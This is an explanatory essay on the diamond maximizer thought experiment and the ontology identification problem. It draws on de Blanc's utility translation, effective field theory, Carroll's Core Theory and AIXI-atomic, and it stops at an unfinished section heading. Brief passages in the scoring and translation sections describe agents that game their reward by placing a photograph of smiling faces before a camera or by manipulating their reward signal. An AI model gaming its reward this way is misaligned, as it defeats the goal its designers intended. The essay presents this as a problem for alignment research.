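# Goals about ordinary matter, pursued with extreme machinery: where a goal is evaluated and where an agent's instruments operate

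## The diamond maker and its reactor

An agent can have a goal about ordinary matter and pursue it with machines that work under conditions in which ordinary matter falls apart. The usual example of an agent with such a goal is the diamond maximizer, an imagined agent that turns as much matter as it can into diamond. It comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Suppose that this agent powers its workshop with a fusion reactor. The diamonds are cold, solid and easy to count, while the reactor's fuel is a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons at around a hundred million degrees. To choose between reactor designs, the agent has to predict what that gas will do, and the idea of a diamond doesn't help it do that. Writers whose arguments bear on the case disagree about whether this gap between what the goal describes and what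 the agent must predict threatens the goal.

### Why diamond

*Diamond maximizer*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, poses the problem of describing a computer program that would create roughly as much diamond as any agent physically could. The computer may be as large as the designer likes, so slow hardware cannot explain a failure. Human values are hard to state, and a designer who fails to give them to a machine may blame that difficulty. The goal of making diamond is not subtle, so any trouble that remains must have another source.

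Thought experiments of this kind more often use paperclips. According to an early summary in the page's revision history on LessWrong, a discussion site that carries a copy, diamond was chosen because it is easier to define exactly. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons, and a covalent bond is a link in which two atoms share electrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. Early versions of the page had "three" instead of "four", until a reader queried it. Carbon atoms that each bond to three others make graphite, so an agent built to that definition would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

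Even the corrected rule is slightly less precise than it looks. It counts each molecule of neopentane, a light hydrocarbon, as one atom of diamond, because the central carbon atom has four carbon neighbours. This doesn't divert the maximizer from making diamond, because the same carbon scores far more as a real crystal. A deeper doubt concerns the word "carbon", because nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which consist of quarks, which may consist of something that nobody has found. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* therefore calls the definition only "crisp-seeming".

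The published accounts don't specify the maximizer's power supply. The reactor is an addition to them, and the arguments that apply to it come mostly from discussions of other cases. The addition is plausible because fully achieving the goal would take nuclear machinery, even if the agent had all the electricity it needed. LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes success as turning most of the mass in the universe into carbon and then diamond. Chemistry only rearranges atoms, so making carbon from hydrogen or helium requires nuclear reactions.

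### Scoring an outcome and predicting it

A plan is a course of action open to the agent, and an outcome is the state of the world the plan leads to. A history also includes every state along the way. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. For the diamond maximizer, that number is the amount of diamond, although accounts differ on whether to count it once at the end or add it up over time.

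The score depends on the diamond in the world, not on the evidence of it that reaches the agent. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute technical report, Soares (2015) describes an agent whose rewards depend on smiling faces in its video feed. The agent can earn high rewards by fixing a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. An agent that wanted its webcam to show diamonds would find a similar shortcut. Soares concludes that success has to be measured by the history of the environment itself.

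An ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that a goal or model uses to describe the world. In a deliberately unrealistic example from Arbital, the agent's model represents every carbon atom as a token labeled 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is a count of the 6s whose list consists of exactly four other 6s. That goal's ontology contains atoms and bonds but nothing smaller.

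The agent uses its world model to predict the results of its actions. The model has its own ontology, which may be much richer than the goal's. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper on agents that replace their models, treats "model" and "ontology" as the same thing. The reactor is a reason to distinguish them, since the agent needs to reason about neutrons to run the machine but only about carbon to score the product.

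De Blanc also writes that agents "predict and evaluate" the results of their actions using a model. The phrase covers two tasks, and they come up separately in a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. When they discuss goals, they imagine rating a system by how much diamond its environment contains after it has acted. When they discuss decisions, they start from a simple recipe: go through the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the one with the highest expected utility. (They add that nobody has a satisfactory general account of "what would happen", a difficulty that arises for cold machinery as much as for hot.) For a plan *p*, the expected utility is

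EU(*p*) = Σ P(*h* | *p*) × U(*h*)

where the sum runs over the possible histories *h*, P(*h* | *p*) is the probability of a history if the agent adopts the plan, and U(*h*) is the score of that history. Scoring supplies U. Predicting supplies P.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the second factor. Suppose a workshop on solar power is certain to make 300 tonnes of diamond, while a workshop on fusion power will make 1,000 tonnes if the reactor works and nothing if it fails. With utility proportional to tonnage, the agent should build the reactor if it has more than a 30 per cent chance of working. On any reading of the goal, 1,000 tonnes of diamond scores higher than 300, so the decision depends entirely on that probability.

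That probability depends on processes that a rule counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours does not include, such as neutrons striking lithium. The easiest fusion fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive and scarce, so designers plan to line the reactor with ceramics containing lithium, which produces tritium when struck by fast neutrons from the reaction. If the lining produces too little, the reactor runs out of fuel and the diamonds are never made.

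An agent's evaluation domain is the part of the world, and the range of conditions, whose state determines how well the agent has achieved its goal. Its operating regime is the set of physical conditions (energy per particle, temperature, density) in which its instruments work. The maximizer's evaluation domain covers an enormous region, since a diamond counts wherever it is, but a narrow range of conditions, since a carbon atom counts only where its bonds hold. The operating regime depends on the instrument. A press that squeezes graphite into diamond works at a fraction of an electronvolt of thermal energy per atom, well inside the range in which bonds survive, while a fusion reactor works far outside that range.

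### How far apart the energies lie

Physicists compare such conditions by the energy per particle, measured in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. An object's total energy is a poor guide. A speeding bullet carries enough energy to kill, but only about 0.01 eV per proton, too little to break a chemical bond.

| Process or limit | Energy | Multiple of one carbon–carbon bond |
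|---|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon bond | 3.6 eV | 1 |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion, energy released per reaction | about 1.8 × 10⁷ eV | about 5 million |
| Upper end of well-tested particle physics | about 10¹¹ eV | about 28 billion |

The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, collides protons with a total energy of about 10¹³ eV. The many constituents of each proton share this energy, so 10¹¹ eV is a reasonable estimate of the energy up to which experiments have thoroughly explored collisions between individual particles.

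To compare the first two rows, one fusion reaction releases as much energy as the total bond energy of about 2.4 million carbon atoms in diamond. Each carbon atom has four bonds, each shared by two atoms, so there are two bonds per atom. At 3.6 eV per bond, that makes about 7.2 eV per atom, while a single fusion reaction releases 17.6 million eV (the table rounds this up).

The contrast is even greater by weight, because the fuel nuclei are light. Completely fusing one gram of deuterium and tritium would release about as much energy as is needed to separate nearly six tonnes of diamond into individual atoms. This comparison of energies is a poor guide to how much diamond a gram of fuel could make, which depends on the raw material and the efficiency of the workshop.

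The energy released in a reaction also differs from the energy of the particles that go into it. At a hundred million degrees, the typical thermal energy in the fuel is a little under 9,000 eV per particle. Even that is more than 2,000 times the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, and no diamond could exist in such a gas.

### Two senses of "extreme"

Machinery can be extreme because the terms used to state the goal do not describe what happens inside the machine, or because the machine depends on untested physics. These raise different concerns, though they are easy to confuse because both suggest that the agent is dealing with something unfamiliar. In the first case, the agent may have excellent theories of its machine and still need to work out how they connect with its goal. In the second, it may lack trustworthy theories of the machine.

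A fusion reactor relies on well-tested physics, even though it sounds extreme. The energy of a fusion reaction is less than 1/5,000 of the highest energies at which particle physics is well tested. The Sun runs on fusion, and research on reactors goes back to the 1940s. Building a power station remains hard. As of 2025, only the National Ignition Facility in the United States had produced a fusion reaction that gave out more energy than its lasers delivered to the target, and a plant that sold electricity would have to do far better. This is hard because the unstable gas is difficult to confine, heat and model, not because the laws that govern its particles are unknown. The maximizer might well misjudge its reactor, as an engineer who knows mechanics well can misjudge a bridge.

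Whether a machine falls outside the goal's vocabulary depends on how the designer wrote the goal. Arbital's toy model treats carbon as a basic token, so its vocabulary can't describe fusion at all. Arbital's fuller definition of diamond mentions nuclei, protons and the strong force that binds them, so it includes some of the terms needed to describe a reactor. But it uses them only to distinguish carbon from other elements, and doesn't cover how fast deuterium and tritium fuse or what happens to the neutrons. The situation would be different for an agent whose goal was to make helium, because its reactor produces helium.

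The two senses can also differ in the other direction. An agent might have the goal of causing particle collisions at 10¹⁵ eV. Its accelerator would operate beyond the well-tested range, but the goal's vocabulary would describe the collisions exactly. A diamond maximizer powered by an undiscovered process at the same energy would face both kinds of difficulty.

### The question and four answers to it

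The question is whether an agent's goal is at risk when the agent can still count the finished diamonds but has to choose its plans using physics that the goal's terms don't cover.

One view is that the machinery leaves the goal intact, because a diamond counts the same however the agent made it and the behaviour of ordinary matter is insulated from what happens at much higher energies. Another is that the goal must be translated before the agent can plan, since, as de Blanc argues, a goal stated in the terms of an old model may have no clear meaning in the new model the agent has to plan with. A third view, which some arguments support, is that everything along the way counts towards the score, including the reactor. This has something in common with the physicist Max Tegmark's remark, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that a truly well-defined goal would specify the arrangement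 of every particle in the universe at the end of time. A fourth view is that two linked descriptions are enough. The agent can think in atoms when it does chemistry and in nuclear physics when it does nuclear engineering, as any realistic diamond maximizer would, according to Arbital.

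## The view that extreme machinery leaves the goal intact

Suppose that the diamond maximizer's utility depends on a history only through the amount of diamond in it. Write D(*h*) for that amount and *f* for the rule that turns an amount into a score, so that U(*h*) = *f*(D(*h*)). All histories with the same amount of diamond then have the same score, and the sum for a plan's expected utility can run over amounts of diamond *d* instead of histories:

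EU(*p*) = Σ P(*d* | *p*) × *f*(*d*)

The reactor no longer appears in the scoring. Its temperature, its fuel supply and where its neutrons go matter only because they change P(*d* | *p*), the probability that plan *p* ends with a given amount of diamond. That probability is a question of fact, so the agent can be wrong about it or change its estimate without changing what it wants.

In the earlier choice, solar power would give 300 tonnes for certain, and fusion would give either 1,000 tonnes or nothing. An agent that gives the reactor a 60 per cent chance of working expects 600 tonnes from it and starts to build. If the agent then learns that the lithium lining may yield too little tritium and lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, the expected amount falls to 200 tonnes and the agent switches to solar power without any change in *f*.

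The algebra assumes that D(*h*) stays well defined however much physics the agent learns. If a discovery about heavy particles could change how carbon atoms bond, or whether they exist, the count would be in doubt. But matter at low energies behaves almost the same way whatever happens at much higher energies, and physicists can estimate the size of the difference.

### How a theory leaves out high-energy detail

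An effective theory is accurate within a limited range of conditions and omits finer detail. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018) gives the example of bridges, which engineers design using Newton's laws, the theory of elasticity and a few measured numbers, such as the stiffness of steel. They don't need to know that the Higgs boson exists or what its mass is.

Particle physicists have had similar success without knowing the underlying physics. *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026) traces how Steven Weinberg arrived at effective theories in the 1960s while looking for a more efficient way to calculate low-energy processes involving the strong force. In 1966, physicists worked out how short-lived particles called pions scatter off one another before they had a theory of the quarks inside pions.

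A cluster of electric charges shows why this can work. Let *a* be the width of the cluster and *r* the distance to an observer. Leaving out the dependence on direction, the electric potential is

V = (1/*r*) × [*c*₀ + *c*₁(*a*/*r*) + *c*₂(*a*/*r*)² + …]

where *c*₀ stands for the total charge, *c*₁ describes how lopsided the cluster is, and later constants describe finer features. For a cluster one millimetre wide and a metre away, each term is about a thousand times smaller than the one before. The observer can measure the first few constants from a distance and predict the potential accurately, without ever seeing the individual charges.

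Particle physicists use energies instead of distances, because probing smaller things takes more energy. The ratio *a*/*r* becomes *E*/Λ, where *E* is the energy of the process and Λ is the cutoff, the energy above which they no longer trust the theory.

McKenzie (2024), in *No grounds for effective theories*, sets out how the high-energy detail drops out. The starting point is a theory of a field, with a constant *g* for the strength of its interactions. The physicist divides the field's oscillations into those above the cutoff and those below it. Any prediction involves a sum over everything the field might do, and the physicist carries out the high-energy part of that sum first. This replaces the individual high-energy oscillations with their average effect on the low-energy ones. What remains is a new Lagrangian (the expression from which physicists derive a field's behaviour) that contains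 only low-energy oscillations:

L = L₀(*g*\*) + Σ *g*ₙ (*E*/Λ)ⁿ Oₙ

L₀ has the same form as the original theory, but the constant *g* has moved to a new value, *g*\*. The sum contains all of the infinitely many further interactions Oₙ that the theory's symmetries allow, each with its own constant. Each is multiplied by a power of *E*/Λ, so far below the cutoff only a few are large enough to affect a prediction at any given level of accuracy. If they all mattered, the theory would be useless, because nobody can measure infinitely many constants.

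Low-energy physics is insulated from high-energy physics on the condition that its constants come from low-energy measurements. The condition matters because the move from *g* to *g*\* can be large. In Manohar's example, if one fixes the strength of the strong force at very high energies and then varies the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, the mass of the proton varies as the 2/27th power of the top quark's. Doubling the top quark's mass would make every proton about 5 per cent heavier, and every diamond heavier by roughly the same proportion. A bridge-builder would find it hard to work out the density of steel from the top quark, but can weigh a piece of steel instead, and the reading already includes whatever the top quark contributes. The maximizer can do the same with a diamond.

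### Bond energy against the cutoff

Unknown physics could begin just above the well-tested range, so its upper end, 10¹¹ eV, is a cautious choice for Λ. For a carbon–carbon bond, the ratio is

*E*/Λ = 3.6 / 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹

Unknown physics changes the bond by about four parts in a hundred billion if the leading correction is proportional to this ratio, and by about one part in 10²¹ if it is proportional to the ratio's square. The power depends on which interactions the symmetries allow, and both figures assume that the constant of proportionality is roughly one.

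The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the electrons in an atom move faster than the bond energy suggests. Hydrogen provides a check on how much physics near 10¹¹ eV affects an atom. The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, acts through particles called W bosons, whose mass of about 8 × 10¹⁰ eV is close to the cutoff. According to Manohar's earlier lectures, *Effective Field Theories*, a calculation that ignores the weak force can give hydrogen's energy levels to an accuracy of (*m*ₑα/*M*_W)². Here *m*ₑα is the electron's typical momentum, about 3,700 eV in the units particle physicists use, and *M*_W is the mass of the W boson, so the accuracy is about two parts in 10¹⁵. Hydrogen's binding energy is 13.6 eV, so this corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ eV. In the 2018 lectures, Manohar says the weak force starts to matter at about 10⁻¹³ eV, which is within a factor of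 a few of that result.

Changing the amount of diamond requires making or breaking bonds, which takes several electronvolts per atom. A shift of 10⁻¹³ eV is more than ten trillion times too small.

Estimates of this kind depend on what one wants to predict. The weak force barely changes hydrogen's energy levels, but it is the main cause of a tiny difference in behaviour between atoms and their mirror images, because the electromagnetic and strong forces act on both in the same way. An agent with a goal about that difference would have to account for the weak force, but the maximizer can leave it out because it only counts bonds.

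### The decoupling theorem

The estimate assumes that undiscovered heavy particles would obey the same pattern. Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that, for a wide class of theories, they would. *Emergence* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which two systems interact and one has a much higher characteristic energy than the other. The high-energy system then affects the low-energy one by changing the constants of the low-energy theory. Any remaining effects shrink as the heavy particles get heavier.

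Manohar works through an example with a charged particle of mass *m*. The measured strength of an electric charge increases slightly with the energy of the probe, because short-lived charged particles around it partly screen it. Every kind of charged particle contributes to this drift. When the energy of the probe, μ, is far above *m*, the particle contributes *e*³/12π², where *e* is the electric charge. When μ is far below *m*, it contributes

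(*e*³/60π²) × (μ²/*m*²)

which is smaller by a factor of μ²/5*m*². At a hundredth of the particle's mass, its contribution is one fifty-thousandth of the full amount. (In another common method of calculation the heavy particle doesn't drop out by itself. Physicists remove it by hand at the crossover and adjust the constants, and the measurable predictions are the same.)

*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) lists three conditions for the theorem. The full theory must be renormalisable, meaning that adjusting a finite number of constants is enough to remove the infinities from its predictions. The heavy masses must be well separated from the light ones, and the process must take place at energies far below the heavy masses. A known exception involves particles that get their mass entirely from their interaction with a background field. The heavier such a particle is, the more strongly it interacts.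 *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) explains that the stronger interaction can cancel the effect of the greater mass, so the particle's influence doesn't fade.

This happens with the weak force, which requires the bottom quark to have the top quark as a partner, however heavy the top quark is. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* describes this exception, but also notes that the theory of the strong force works as well with five kinds of quark as with six. The exception has little bearing on diamond, because the strong force holds nuclei together and electromagnetism holds atoms and crystals together.

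### Carroll's everyday-life regime

The physicist Sean Carroll uses these results to argue that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are completely known. He means the Core Theory, which is Wilczek's name in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) for the accepted theories of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces together with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Core Theory doesn't cover dark matter or the Big Bang, and Carroll doesn't offer it as a final theory.

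The argument depends on distinguishing levels of description from regimes, or ranges of conditions. As Carroll notes in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, scientists can describe the same object at several levels, and a theory at any one level is accurate within some domain. The same diamond can be described at one level as a lattice of bonded atoms and at another as a configuration of quantum fields. A cold diamond and a hot plasma are different things in different regimes, but the Core Theory describes both. On this view, an agent that turns from its diamonds to its reactor moves to a different regime but can keep using the same theory.

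Carroll limits the Core Theory's domain to cases where gravity is weak and interacting particles exchange less than about 10¹¹ eV. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100 eV. They would fall outside the domain only if physicists had overestimated the energy limit by a factor of more than a billion.

The everyday-life regime lies inside this domain. Carroll says it includes everything people generally do, short of falling into a black hole or reaching into the beam of a powerful particle accelerator. The Core Theory also covers fusion reactors, though they are hardly part of everyday life, because a fusion reaction's energy is less than 1/5,000 of the limit. The square of that ratio is about three parts in a hundred million, which is much larger than the figure for a bond but negligible compared with the other uncertainties of building a reactor.

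Carroll (2010), in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, accepts that undiscovered particles may well exist. Because they have escaped detection, however, they must be too heavy to produce, too short-lived to detect or too weakly interacting to influence ordinary matter. New forces must be too weak or too short in range. His later post on the blog Preposterous Universe, *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, adds a reason to trust the searches. In quantum field theory, crossing symmetry ties the rate of one process to the rates of others with the same particles rearranged. If a new particle bounced off electrons often enough to matter in a solid, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles should produce it at a related rate, so accelerators with enough energy would have made it.

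### Sunlight

According to a Santa Fe Institute news report on a 2021 paper by Carroll, *The quantum field theory on which the everyday world supervenes* (2022), the Core Theory explains everyday experiences such as the warmth of sunlight. Yet sunlight is produced under conditions nothing like everyday ones, in a core that is at about 15 million degrees and more than ten times as dense as lead. Even there, as Silver (2026) explains in *The Tunnel at the Beginning of Light*, the average proton has far too little energy to overcome another proton's electrical repulsion under classical physics. Fusion happens because quantum mechanics gives protons a small chance of getting through this barrier.

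Nineteenth-century physicists thought that the Sun shone because it was slowly shrinking under its own gravity. Their successors replaced that explanation with fusion, which raised the Sun's expected lifetime from some tens of millions of years to about ten billion, but gave people no reason to reconsider whether they enjoyed sunlight. The enjoyment of sunlight is like *f*, while predicting the Sun's lifetime is a matter for P.

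The parallel with the reactor is close but imperfect. The outer layers of the Sun absorb the energy from the core and re-emit it at the surface, mostly as light of a few electronvolts or less, so almost all of what reaches the skin arrives at ordinary energies. The exceptions are mostly neutrinos, which pass through the body without noticeable effect. A workshop next to a reactor has much less material between it and the fuel, so fast neutrons may reach the product.

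### Doubts about the claim

Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computer science blog, suggests that leading thinkers of many periods, from the ancient Greeks to the physicists after Newton, would also have said that they knew the physics of everyday life. Carroll had already partly answered this objection in a follow-up to his first post, Preposterous Universe's *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (2010). He argues that nobody today can point to an everyday fact that the known laws fail to explain, whereas a century ago anyone could have pointed to sunshine or the solidity of tables.

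A commenter on that post objected that physicists of the 1880s wouldn't have seen the problem either, since gravitational contraction seemed to explain the Sun. The objection is fair, and it makes the lack of known anomalies weaker evidence than it looks. A better reply is that an effective theory, unlike Newton's, comes with a cutoff above which it may fail and a rule for the size of the errors below it. A revolution in physics above 10¹¹ eV would therefore not change the estimates for carbon bonds. A failure of quantum field theory itself at low energies would change them, and Carroll admits that he can't rule one out. He asks sceptics to specify how they would change the equations without contradicting existing experiments.

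Other commenters worry that the Core Theory could be wrong about complicated things without anyone noticing, because it is so hard to apply to them. Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a large biological molecule directly from its equations. The physicist Don Page raises a narrower doubt in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), where he notes that there is almost no direct evidence on whether the theory fully describes conscious beings. These doubts matter more for brains than for diamonds, because diamond is a simple crystal whose properties chemists have measured directly. The maximizer can use those measurements whether or not anyone ever derives them from quantum fields.

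Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions a more basic assumption, that what happens at large scales always depends on what happens at small ones. Adlam argues that the mathematics linking the scales in quantum field theory is, with certain exceptions, reversible, so it doesn't by itself show which scale depends on which. Adlam offers this as a reason for doubt, not as proof. If Adlam is right, Carroll's picture of an everyday world resting on a layer of quantum fields may need revising. The case for separation would be weakened less, because it requires low-energy laws to work with constants measured at low energies, and they would do so whichever scale depended on the other.

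### Stable laws and unpredictable machines

Strong gravity is a more definite limit. Carroll's condition is that the gravitational potential, expressed as a pure number, must be much less than one. It is about two millionths at the surface of the Sun and approaches one only near objects such as black holes and neutron stars. An ambitious maximizer might have a reason to work near a black hole, because gas spiralling into one can release about 6 per cent of its mass as energy, and much more if the hole spins rapidly, while deuterium–tritium fusion releases less than 0.4 per cent. General relativity describes the gas outside the hole well, but Carroll's argument doesn't cover a machine that depends on the quantum behaviour of the hole itself. Diamonds stored at a safe distance from such a machine would still be ordinary diamonds, but the agent would have less reason to trust its predictions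 of how many there would be.

Predictions can fail even where every law is known. Carroll compares the Core Theory to the rules of chess, which a person can know completely without being a grandmaster. The reactor's turbulent fuel is a good example. McKenzie notes that turbulent systems lack the clean separation of scales that effective theories need. Large and small eddies affect each other, so an engineer can't replace the small ones with a few constants and be sure of the result.

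A machine can also carry the effects of high-energy physics into the ordinary world. In a comment on *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, a reader named Travis imagines a physicist who drinks a beer because the Large Hadron Collider has revealed a new particle. Another reader replies that the known laws are enough to trace events from the light of the physicist's screen to the hand on the glass. Travis answers that nobody could predict that the physicist would drink the beer without knowing whether the particle would set off the detector. Both are right, because the particle leaves the laws that govern the beer unchanged but affects whether the physicist drinks it. Decoupling applies to processes at energies far below the heavy particle's mass, and accelerators are built to exceed those energies.

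The fusion reactor similarly operates outside the range of chemistry, at energies far below the Core Theory's cutoff of 10¹¹ eV. Chemistry is an effective theory that treats nuclei as permanent, so it stops working when collisions are energetic enough to change them. An agent that knew only chemistry could count its diamonds perfectly but could not estimate what the reactor would do. It also could not easily work this out from its diamonds, because most nuclear detail has little effect on chemical bonds, so measuring the bonds reveals little about it.

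## The view that the goal must be translated before any planning

Suppose the agent that knew only chemistry now learns nuclear physics. It can estimate what the reactor will do, but its new model describes the world in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal is still a rule for counting carbon atoms, and if nothing in the new model corresponds to that term, the rule has nothing to count. This agent faces an ontological crisis, meaning that its goal is not well defined in its new world model.

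In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) credits de Blanc with first defining the problem and compares it to a loss of faith. A devout Christian who stops believing in God may still want to help the poor, but has to find a new basis for that goal.

De Blanc holds that an agent must resolve the crisis before it can make plans towards its goals. The expected utility of a plan is a sum of terms P(*h* | *p*) × U(*h*). If the new model produces histories of protons and electrons but U is defined only for histories of atoms, the agent can calculate P(*h* | *p*) but not U(*h*). De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may not contain atoms at all.

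A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way, choosing actions to maximise a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, but these still score the history of the agent's interactions with its environment. De Blanc rejects this approach because an agent may manipulate its reward signal, like the agent that fixes a photograph in front of its camera.

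### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc keeps the old utility function and adds a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. To score a new state, the agent finds the old state that corresponds to it and looks up the utility of that. The map is probabilistic, because a new state may have no exact counterpart. If φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *o*, the translated utility is the average

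U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the old states.

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both models have the same actions and possible readings, but they may have different numbers of states.

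De Blanc finds φ from how the states behave rather than from their names, since a designer may not understand a model that the agent has learned for itself. A second map, φ⁻¹, takes old states to new ones, but it need not be an exact inverse of φ. One can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. If the maps are good, this prediction will be close to the one computed directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other.

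Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities for an action in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables that link states to sensor readings. De Blanc looks for the pair of maps that minimises

Σ [KL(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + KL(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹)] + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sum runs over the actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they match. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because those in the paper's displayed formula multiply matrices of incompatible sizes.)

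### The corridor

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

The obvious answer is for the agent to still stand at the right end. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than it expected. To find the maps, de Blanc's program started from random values and repeatedly made small improvements. This kind of search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and the program found several of these. The best of ten runs gave the following translation.

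| New location | Corresponding old location | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The translated goal is the obvious one, even though the old model simulates the new corridor poorly. An agent at new location 2 that moves right will arrive at new location 3. A prediction made through the old model starts at old location 2, moves to old location 3 and then translates back, which gives new location 4 with a probability of about 72 per cent and the correct answer with only 28 per cent. De Blanc's goal is still translated correctly because it depends only on which new location corresponds to the old right end, and the map identifies that location with near certainty.

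The translation would work less well for a goal about the interior. If the agent had scored the old locations 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the translated scores would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, so a step near either end would be worth twice as much as a step in the middle. Nothing in the original goal implies that pattern. De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle location of the five comes back as itself only about 28 per cent of the time.

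De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt, impractical for large models, and leaves open how to handle continuous models or an agent whose sensors change. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) interprets De Blanc's paper as saying that small changes of ontology should barely change the utility function's structure, and notes that much work remains to determine when a model's answers survive such changes.

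Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a related translation for people who judge an AI system's behaviour. Their map goes from the features of a richer model to the features in which a person thinks. It must be linear and consistent with what the person believes on seeing each observation. If such a map exists, the richer model can represent any values that fit the person's way of thinking. Under a further condition, designers can use the richer model to infer the person's values from feedback without writing out the translation. De Blanc's agent gets no such feedback, so it needs the map itself.

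### An agent whose every hypothesis is made of atoms

An Arbital page, which Pärnpuu attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AIXI-atomic, an agent that does not translate its goal. The page starts from the difficulty of giving AIXI a goal about diamond. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its sensory inputs. A program may predict a webcam's pictures perfectly, but there is no general way to look inside an arbitrary program and find the number of diamonds.

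AIXI-atomic avoids this difficulty by considering only hypotheses in which diamonds are easy to find. Its imagined designers know the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, containing, in LessWrong's version, up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light years. All the simulations use the format from the earlier toy example, with tokens labelled 6 representing carbon atoms, so one counting rule works on all of them.

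The thought experiment sets some other problems aside. Classical atoms can't explain everything physicists had observed by 1900, so the designers add special rules to cover the exceptions they know about. They also give the agent a simple function that converts the simulated light striking its webcam into the data it should expect to receive.

The agent assigns a probability to each atomic universe and updates these probabilities as data arrive. For each action, it counts the diamond-bound carbon atoms that would result in each universe, weights the counts by the probabilities and adds them up. It then takes the action with the highest total over some finite period, assuming it will keep choosing this way. In a universe made of classical atoms, this would be a reasonable design for a diamond maximizer.

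### The giant computer

The real universe contains nuclei and obeys quantum mechanics. When the agent receives results from nuclear experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses describes a universe where they do. It has to find a universe of indivisible atoms that would produce the same data.

A hypothesis that adds a special rule for each surprising result becomes very long as the results accumulate, and the agent gives longer hypotheses lower probabilities. The laws of nuclear and quantum physics are compact by comparison, and a classical universe can contain a computer that simulates them. The computer might be enormous, but the penalty depends on the length of the description, not the number of atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is therefore probably that a huge computer, built of classical atoms, simulates nuclear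 and quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam.

The counting rule now applies to the universe that contains the computer. It counts only tokens labelled 6, which exist only outside the simulation, in the computer's own parts or in the space around it. A carbon atom in the simulation is a pattern in the computer's memory, so the rule does not count it. AIXI-atomic will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Yudkowsky doesn't predict how it would behave, since it is unclear how actions in a simulated world could affect the universe outside.

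A small change to the design has the same result. Suppose the agent can also consider universes made of quarks, but its utility function returns zero for them because it finds no tokens labelled 6. Let *w* be a possible universe and D(*w*, *a*) the amount of diamond the agent counts there if it takes action *a*. The expected total is

Σ P(*w*) × D(*w*, *a*) + Σ P(*w*) × 0

where the first sum runs over the atomic universes and the second over those made of quarks. The second sum is zero for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The agent acts as if the quark universes were impossible, even if it is almost certain that it lives in one. Faced with a plan that would fill a quark universe with diamond and a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of making a gram of diamond out of indivisible carbon, it would choose the gram. In Arbital's metaphor, the agent cares only about diamonds made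 of fundamental carbon.

### The reactor in a world of atoms

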